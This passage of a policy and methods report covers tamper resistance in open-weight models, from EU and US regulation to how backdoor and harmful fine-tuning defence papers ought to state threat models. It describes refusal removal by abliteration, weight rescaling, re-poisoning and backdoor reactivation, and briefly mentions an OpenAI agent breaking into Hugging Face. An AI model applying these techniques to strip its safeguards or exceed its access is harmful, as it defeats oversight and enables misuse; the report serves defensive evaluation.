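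This test, at least as Thinking Machines describes it, was weaker than OpenAI's because it removed the refusals but did not train the models in dangerous skills. Neither document gives scores for the altered versions. Thinking Machines also compared Inkling mainly with models already available to download. This comparison is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release, but the standard it sets becomes more permissive each time somebody publishes a stronger model.

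### Guidance without legal force

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must consider the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Official American guidance is less settled. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks defines terms for describing attackers but does not specify which attackers a developer must test against.

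NIST has also drafted advice for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The practices are voluntary, and NIST invited comments on this second draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models* still listed the draft as under consultation.

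### The EU's one-third threshold

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The FAQ adds that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

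A modifier who crosses the threshold normally has to document only the changes and the new training data. But for the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, anyone who becomes the provider of a modified version has to meet all the safety obligations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). The threshold does not apply to the original developer. If that company trains its own model further, the result counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

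The compute figure is a proxy for the broader test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *General-purpose AI models*, a web page by the law firm CMS, still gave one-third as the indicative threshold in June 2026. The Commission's interpretation is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on that interpretation, and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

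An example shows how far harmful fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. As the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note, the total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. For language models, a common estimate is

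C ≈ 6·N·D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³.

For their harmful fine-tuning, Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples three times each. If an example averages 500 tokens, the run processes 13.5 million tokens. The table compares this with a longer attack, in which O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 300 million tokens.

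| Change to the 8-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Compute | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that reaches the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 |
| Relearning filtered knowledge | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 1/17,000 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 13.5 million | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | about 1/370,000 |
| Abliteration | None | No training | 0 |

LoRA would need somewhat less compute than the formula gives. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that if the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The harmful run would still use only about one fifty-thousandth of that threshold.

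A high compute threshold spares the many firms that fine-tune a model for ordinary business, and lowering it would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to file documentation anyway. The gap left by a high threshold matters more for people who openly publish altered models and for companies that host them. Removing a model's refusals could greatly increase the risk it poses while using almost no compute. Under the broader test, a regulator might argue that this is a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ makes that harder to argue, because it gives the compute threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

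In practice, the Act therefore mostly deals with later modification through the original developer. Providers of models with systemic risk have to test them adversarially and assess the risks of their use, even if they publish the weights. They can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 times the compute of the model in the example. If the developer of that model published it under a free licence, they would probably only have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

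### A framework for deciding what to release

A more specific proposal appeared in November 2026 from Concordia AI, an organisation working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe four kinds of people who might misuse an open-weight model:

| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
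| Ordinary users | Use published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, without changing the weights |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on one machine with public software |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, data and computing power |

All four can get the model as soon as it is public, and the less skilled can use versions that the more skilled have altered. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do, and say that testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before release. They also argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

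The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model maliciously, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as releasing the model in stages or giving access only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

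Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The framework's process is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to developers' judgement. They weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. The framework gives no formula for combining these factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.AI would also be applying rules it helped to write.

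The controls in a staged release end when the developer publishes the weights, and built-in defences have mostly failed under testing. The delay helps only if defenders use the time to prepare, or if the developer learns something that changes its mind about publishing.

### The American dispute over open weights

The debate in Washington reflects concerns that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that many of the best such models are Chinese. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models, according to WXXI News. Republican congressman Andy Ogles warned afterwards that people could use them to build weapons of mass destruction.

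In November, two House committees published a report on American dependence on Chinese models. They found that in August, 60% of American token requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). The committees also warned of security risks that ordinary evaluations might miss. Uren found this warning vague and noted that any AI system might have hidden problems.

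The companies in the report already take some precautions. DoorDash, for example, checks model files against cryptographic hashes and treats the model's outputs as untrusted. Checking hashes does not detect a backdoor that was in the model from the start.

Much of the technology industry opposes restrictions on open weights. On 24 July 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM published a letter urging lawmakers not to restrict them prematurely. According to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, the companies accepted that open weights carry distinct risks but argued that banning them would drive innovation abroad. They added that outside researchers can examine open models and find their weaknesses.

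OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The article notes that most of the signatories have business interests in open models. It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, whose low prices put pressure on both companies. According to the same report, the White House favoured bans on particular models over a general ban.

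The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues for punishing harmful conduct instead of restricting the technology. It raises the question of how a ban would apply to an American company's improved version of a Chinese model, or to a copy hosted in Europe. It also describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an OpenAI agent in July. Hosted models blocked the analysis, so Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, where outsiders could not restrict it.

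Supporters of restrictions can argue that a harmful release is permanent. A restriction would prevent more harm if the new model were much more capable than those people can already download. A ban on Chinese models would not stop people from using altered copies of American models such as Llama or Gemma. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would apply to American developers too.

Some proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, in return for regularly publishing capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter conditions for more advanced models and suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified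 users.

Three federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would regulate developers more generally. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of 4 June, covers companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained the most powerful models. These companies would have to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits every six months and disclose the risks they had assessed before each release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company with lower revenue could publish an equally capable model without meeting these requirements.

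Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on 21 July, would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two days later, representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow or shut them down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* gives the thresholds as $100 million of computing power and $500 million in annual AI revenue, with fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

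A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Unless the bill made an exception, a company above those thresholds might therefore be unable to publish the weights of its largest models, even though the bill is not aimed at open weights.

Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI and the states may act first.

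## What a defence paper should assume and report

Laws and release frameworks leave most of the testing to developers, who rely partly on published research when they choose a defence. A paper that proposes a defence should therefore state which attackers the defence withstood. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives detailed advice on this for defences against adversarial examples. It treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of security is either untestable or false for the trivial reason that an attacker with no limits could tamper with the weights.

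Carlini and colleagues ask defence papers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For attacks on a defended model, it helps to split capabilities into access, budget and timing, and to identify the victim as well.

### Six things to state

The attacker's goal has to be specific enough to score whether an attack achieved it. For a purified model, the paper should name the behaviour the attacker wants and the inputs on which they want it. For a safety-tuned model, an attack succeeds if it produces a copy of the model that is both harmful and capable.

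When describing the attacker's access, a defence paper should list separately what the attacker can read and what they can change. The difference matters for attacks such as Min and colleagues' reactivation attack, in which the attacker ends by submitting an ordinary input but first needs a copy of the purified model that they can train.

The attacker's budget should be one that a real attacker could have. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack. All six were possible in practice, but research on poisoning and backdoors often assumed that the attacker could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data, and research on attacks through queries assumed too many queries. The paper gives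 the example of a company where an attacker can reach only 1% of the data. Even a small share may be enough to attack a language model. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share, so a defence paper should report both.

Whoever moves last has the advantage. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain that a defender can collect examples of the attacker's method and train against them if the attacker has to commit first, but otherwise needs a defence that holds against every method the attacker might choose. A provider of a fine-tuning service can respond after every upload, while a developer who publishes weights can't respond after release.

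The victim belongs in the threat model because it determines whether the person training the model will cooperate with the defence.

Knowledge is the part on which researchers have the firmest rule, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

A stated threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. Carlini and colleagues write that an attack outside the stated limits can be useful research but does not break the defence. If a paper claims its method withstands retuning on ten poisoned pictures, a failure at 500 does not refute that claim, although it may show that the claim was too narrow to be very useful.

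### An attacker who knows the defence

The rule comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. A system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

In BackdoorAlign, the provider places a secret prompt before everything a customer sends. This prompt is arguably hard to replace and hard to keep secret. Replacing it would mean retraining the customer's copy of the model, and the customer might get the model to repeat the prompt or reveal parts of it. Using a different prompt for each copy would at least limit the damage from a leak.

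An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge to design the attack. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attackers to be of very limited value, because existing attacks were built to beat existing defences and a new defence can make them fail by accident. For example, many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, and some defences scramble it without removing the damaging inputs. An attacker can often still find those inputs by querying the model or using a different loss function. Booster, which flattens the harmful loss, may have a similar weakness.

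Researchers took this advice, but it did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been through some adaptive testing, and got around every one of them.

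Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some papers also optimised a quantity that did not properly measure success, so even a perfect search could have failed. Every team whose defence was attacked acknowledged that the new attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

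Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Capable AI agents may have made this less true since then. An automatic search over attack settings, like the one in TamperBench, is still useful as a minimum test, but it covers only the attacks built into it.

The same problem has reappeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

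An adaptive test of purification should let the attacker create the backdoor already knowing the defence. An attacker who knows that PAM depends on reconstructing the trigger would choose one that is hard to reconstruct. They could also purify their own backdoored copy with the same method and use the purified copy to prepare altered triggers. The transfer experiments described earlier prepared the attack on networks purified by other methods, so they may underestimate how well the attack would work if the attacker knew the victim's method.

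### Doubling the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack was strong enough by doubling the number of iterations and seeing whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack stopped too early and the defence has not passed. They also suggest plotting success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off. They point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

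*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes the same argument about time. If it takes one second to find an adversarial example against one defence and ten seconds against another, the second defence is no more robust.

Zloczower and colleagues adapted this check to harmful fine-tuning by tracking harmfulness and capability through a long attack. But the check needs care when the attacker trains the model. An adversarial example has to stay within a fixed distance of the original picture, so a search for one eventually stops improving. Training on poisoned examples has no such limit, so researchers who tested purification methods until the curve levelled off would find that every method fails.

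It would be better to double the training steps and the number of poisoned examples separately, and to plot the same curves for a model that never had a backdoor. An attacker who controls the training can easily add steps, but adding poisoned examples may increase the risk of discovery. A fixed limit on steps is also reasonable if somebody enforces it, as when a provider caps the number of passes customers can make through their data.

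### Counting updates

"Resists 1,000 steps" sounds like a measurement of the model, but it also depends on the attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a paper from October, define the number of updates formally:

τ = min { t ≥ 0 : E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε }

Here θ_t is the weights after t updates, and L is the loss on the attacker's examples, which falls as the model learns them. E averages the loss over random choices in the attack, such as the order of the examples. τ is the first update at which this average is no higher than the chosen level ε, or infinity if that never happens.

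The number τ is meaningful only for a specified attack, including which weights it trains, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the step size. To claim resistance to a family of attacks, a developer needs the smallest τ for any attack in that family.

Rosati and colleagues include a toy model simple enough to solve exactly. It has one weight θ, and its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the answer the attacker wants. With learning rate γ, each update multiplies the loss by (1 − γ)², which gives

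τ = ⌈ log(L₀/ε) / (−2·log(1 − γ)) ⌉

where L₀ is the loss at release and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose L₀ is 0.8 and the attack succeeds at 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the attacker needs 1,040 updates, so a paper could truthfully report that the model resists 1,000 steps.

The next table changes the attack but not the model. It assumes that harmless examples in a batch have no effect on θ, so a batch that is 10% harmful moves the weight a tenth as far. One cent per step is roughly what O'Brien and colleagues' long attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model would have cost. The last column is for a hypothetical model that costs 100 times as much to train.

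| Learning rate | Harmful share of data | Steps needed | Cost at $0.01 a step | Cost at $1 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 1,040 | $10.40 | $1,040 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1,040 | $10.40 | $1,040 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 104 | $1.04 | $104 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 10 | $0.10 | $10 |

The model that resists 1,000 training steps at a low learning rate fails within ten at a higher one. In a real network, the attacker cannot raise the learning rate indefinitely, because very large steps damage the model's other abilities. A paper should therefore search for the fastest attack that leaves the model useful, and report its cost in money as well as steps. It should also test separately whether the model's answers would help anyone commit a crime, because a low loss shows only that the model has learned to predict the attacker's examples.

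### Why removing information is not a guarantee

Rosati and colleagues show that even if a model contains no information about a dangerous subject, an attacker won't necessarily need a long time to teach the model that subject. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another.

Their counterexample is a model that multiplies its input x by a weight a. The input is either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it always outputs 0, which contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1. One update with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves a to 1, so a model released with no relevant knowledge becomes perfect after a single step.

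Two models can behave identically and still learn at different speeds. Language models compute how much attention to give each word by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If someone multiplies the weights for the queries by 8 and divides those for the keys by 8, the products stay the same, and so do the model's answers. But under ordinary gradient descent, the effective learning rate is multiplied by 64 for the keys and divided by 64 for the queries. Anyone who has the weights can make this change in a single pass, without data or training.

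Rosati and colleagues tried it on the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, training each for 293 updates on questions from WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test:

| Model | Factor applied to queries | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
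| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It could also make the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the filtered one. The paper concludes that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account.

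That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. They sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, and by their own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. The rescaled filtered model was also still six points behind on questions outside the training set, although with three runs per model this could be chance. The attack was much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps, and it trained the model on multiple-choice questions, whose quirks a model can learn without learning much biology.

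The narrower point is convincing. A developer who has removed information cannot conclude that an attacker will need at least a certain number of training steps without also showing something about how the model learns. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. A defence paper should therefore include rescaling, which takes little compute, among its attacks before reporting a number of steps. In a single comparison on a small language model that had been made to forget a task, rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

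### Controls

Min and colleagues used a clean network to show how much of a retuning result was due to the old backdoor. Papers on purification need a similar control to measure the harm the defence itself does to a model. Xu and colleagues provide one by using matching models that were never poisoned, and they credit several earlier papers with running a defence on a clean model.

Their twins revealed an error in BackdoorBench, a public suite for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. For three of its sixteen attacks, the default settings never lower the learning rate during training, which leaves the network less accurate than it should be. A defence that fine-tunes the network completes the training, so it seems to improve accuracy while removing the backdoor.

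One of the three is WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture. Three common defences raised the accuracy of matching models that were never poisoned by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues corrected the learning-rate setting and changed nothing else, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Xu and colleagues also read 48 defence papers in full and found two whose claims not to reduce accuracy depended on the incorrect setting.

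Their own work had a more serious error, which they found in a code review and describe in an appendix. They had used the same random seed to choose the attacker's poisoned pictures and the defender's clean ones, so both sets contained the same pictures. The defender was therefore training on correctly labelled copies of exactly the pictures that the attacker had mislabelled. No real defender could do this without knowing which examples were poisoned.

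Drawing the defender's data independently reduced the number of successful removals in the main experiment from 47 out of 48 to 37. One type of pruning went from 18 successes out of 32 to none. The estimate of how much more accuracy a defence removes from a poisoned network than from a clean one fell from 1.05 points to 0.02. For a language model, the same estimate rose from −0.24 to 1.37. Failing to draw the data independently is an easy mistake to make and hard to see in the results, because it makes a defence look good. Authors can guard against it by using separate seeds for the attacker and defender and publishing which examples each received.

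A defence paper should also report several independent runs. In three of eleven WaNet runs, the backdoor worked on only 37% to 75% of pictures with the trigger before any defence was applied. A paper with a single run might credit its method with removing a backdoor that was weak from the start. The paper should also state how much clean data the defender has, since fine-pruning lowered a clean network's accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.3 points when they had all of it.

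### What a low attack success rate can hide

A defence can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to almost nothing by ruining the model. A network that guesses at random among ten classes picks the attacker's class only about one time in ten, with or without the trigger, and one that always predicts the same class may never pick it. An early version of Xu and colleagues' code recorded networks with 10% accuracy as successful removals. They now also require accuracy to stay within 20 points of its starting level. This rule catches ruined networks, but it would still accept a defence that lowered accuracy by 19 points, which most owners would reject.

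The ASR also misses triggers that still cause errors other than the one the attacker chose, as Chapagain and colleagues pointed out for classifiers. Language models have a subtler form of this problem. If a backdoor makes a model answer every request with one fixed apology, a test that looks for those exact words will count the backdoor as removed even if the model has only reworded the apology slightly.

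For backdoor defences, the most informative figure to add is the share of trigger-bearing inputs that the model handles correctly, next to the same figure for a clean model. For harmful fine-tuning, the equivalent is measuring capability at every point where the paper measures harmfulness, as Zloczower and colleagues and TamperBench do. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model kept refusing or because it stopped working.

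Average attack success rates (ASRs) can also mislead. If one attack succeeds on half of the inputs and another on the other half, each has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every input. Carlini and colleagues recommend running several attacks and recording, for each input, whether any of them worked. This measure is fair only if the attacker can make several attempts and tell which one worked, and an attacker on a monitored system may get only one.

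### How strong should the attacker be?

One reason to assume a very strong attacker is that random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker looking for it might find it quickly. If a very strong attacker can't make the system fail, weaker attackers and chance probably won't either. Assuming a strong attacker also guards against researchers' optimism, since people who have spent months on a defence are rarely the best at imagining how to beat it.

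The case against is that assuming an unrealistic attacker can lead researchers to solve the wrong problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked at work on tiny changes to stop signs that would fool a self-driving car. A vandal could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The researchers also found similar problems with other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines would do better to obscure the number plate than to alter it so that a computer misreads it, because a person may check the photograph.

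Protection against an unlikely attack can also make a system worse at its job. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the error rate on ordinary pictures, so an attacker who submitted ordinary pictures until one went wrong would do better against the defended model. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was not the best choice at any level of attack.

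The same calculation works for backdoors. Suppose a defence costs B points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and lowers the ASR by A points. Let p be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, and let one successful attack do as much harm as h ordinary errors. The defence is worthwhile if

p·h·A > (1 − p)·B

With B = 2, A = 80 and h = 1, the defence is worth using only if attackers supply more than 2.4% of all inputs, which is implausible for most systems. If one successful attack is as bad as 1,000 ordinary errors, the threshold drops to about one input in 40,000. A defence that isn't worth using to sort holiday photographs could therefore easily be worth using at the entrance to a laboratory.

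Evidence about real attackers mostly supports the critics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) cite abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics, which they think is why security staff have not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. They call for precise threat models that take costs into account. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of supposedly real-world attacks. Some would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted, and academics had carried out others without malice, so it is unclear who else would.

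This evidence is several years old, and abliteration shows how quickly a sophisticated attack can become a simple one. Researchers proposing a defence also tend to make convenient assumptions about what real attackers can do.

Much of the disagreement would be resolved if papers distinguished between two claims. A claim that a method removes a backdoor is about the model itself, so it needs a strong test such as retuning. A claim that a method protects a particular kind of user depends on that user's situation, so the method should be tested against an attacker the user could realistically face. A defence that fails the strong test can still be worth using, and Booster, for example, may still suit a fine-tuning service. But a paper that reports only a defence's success against a limited attacker should not call the model tamper-resistant.

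### Three completed threat models

The examples below fill in all six parts. "Re-poisoning" here means any further training of the defended model on examples the attacker chose, including harmful fine-tuning.

| | Purified classifier, used privately | Model behind a fine-tuning service | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get through a company's door as an employee | Get a capable copy that no longer refuses | Get a capable copy that no longer refuses |
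| Knowledge | The old trigger, the purification method and the original backdoored network | The provider's general approach and the result of each job, but no secret prompts | Everything about the model and its defence |
| Access | Can stand in front of the camera and see whether the door opens | Can upload examples, choose a few settings and query the copy | Can read and change every weight |
| Budget | A few attempts at the door, but unlimited work on their own copy | The price of the jobs, and as many accounts and attempts as the provider allows | A sum of money that the paper names |
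| Timing | Plants the backdoor before purification and returns when the system is in use | Acts after safety tuning, but the provider checks every job | Acts after release, when the developer can no longer respond |
| Victim | The company | People outside the service | People outside, including those harmed by copies the attacker shares |
| Is re-poisoning in scope? | Only if the company trains on outside data | Yes | Yes |

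The main test for the private classifier is whether the old trigger, or an altered version of it, still opens the door. The researcher should purify two copies of the backdoored network with the same method but different clean data. They can then develop altered triggers on one copy and try them on the other, which imitates an attacker who knows the method but cannot see the company's network. The triggers should be things a person can wear, and the attacker should get only a few attempts and no class scores. Running the same attack on a clean network would show whether it succeeds because purification failed or because the classifier is easy to fool even without a backdoor.

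This paper should include retuning as a test of how thoroughly the method removes backdoors, and state clearly that the assumed attacker cannot retune the network. If the company later adds photographs from a contractor, re-poisoning becomes a real threat. The researcher should then test re-poisoning under the company's normal training, with a clean network as the control.

In the fine-tuning service, the attacker's purpose is to retrain the model, so a paper has to include re-poisoning. Reviving an old backdoor matters only if the provider's own model once had one. The test should cover the entire process, from the first check on the data to the filters on the finished copy, because an attack that gets past one stage may be caught at another. The attacker should be able to respond to rejections and spread the training over several jobs, within the limits the provider actually enforces. The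 paper also has to report how many honest customers' jobs the defence wrongly blocks, how much it reduces their models' performance, and whether it prevents accidental loss of safety. A customer who unknowingly uploads a poisoned dataset needs a separate threat model, since that customer is a victim and would help with the checks.

For an open-weight release, a defence paper should assume that the attacker can re-poison the model from the first day and chooses when to stop. The researcher should try several kinds of training, search for the best settings, and continue until more training no longer helps or the stated budget runs out. The tests should also include abliteration, rescaling the weights and supplying missing knowledge in the prompt, because these cost almost nothing. For each attack, the researcher should test an undefended model as a control and measure capability. The main result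 should be the cost of the cheapest attack that produces a harmful and useful model, since only one person has to pay it. Reviving an old backdoor is out of scope for an attacker who only wants to change their own copy, but it matters to people who build on the release. A developer who purified the model before publishing it should therefore give them the retuning results too.
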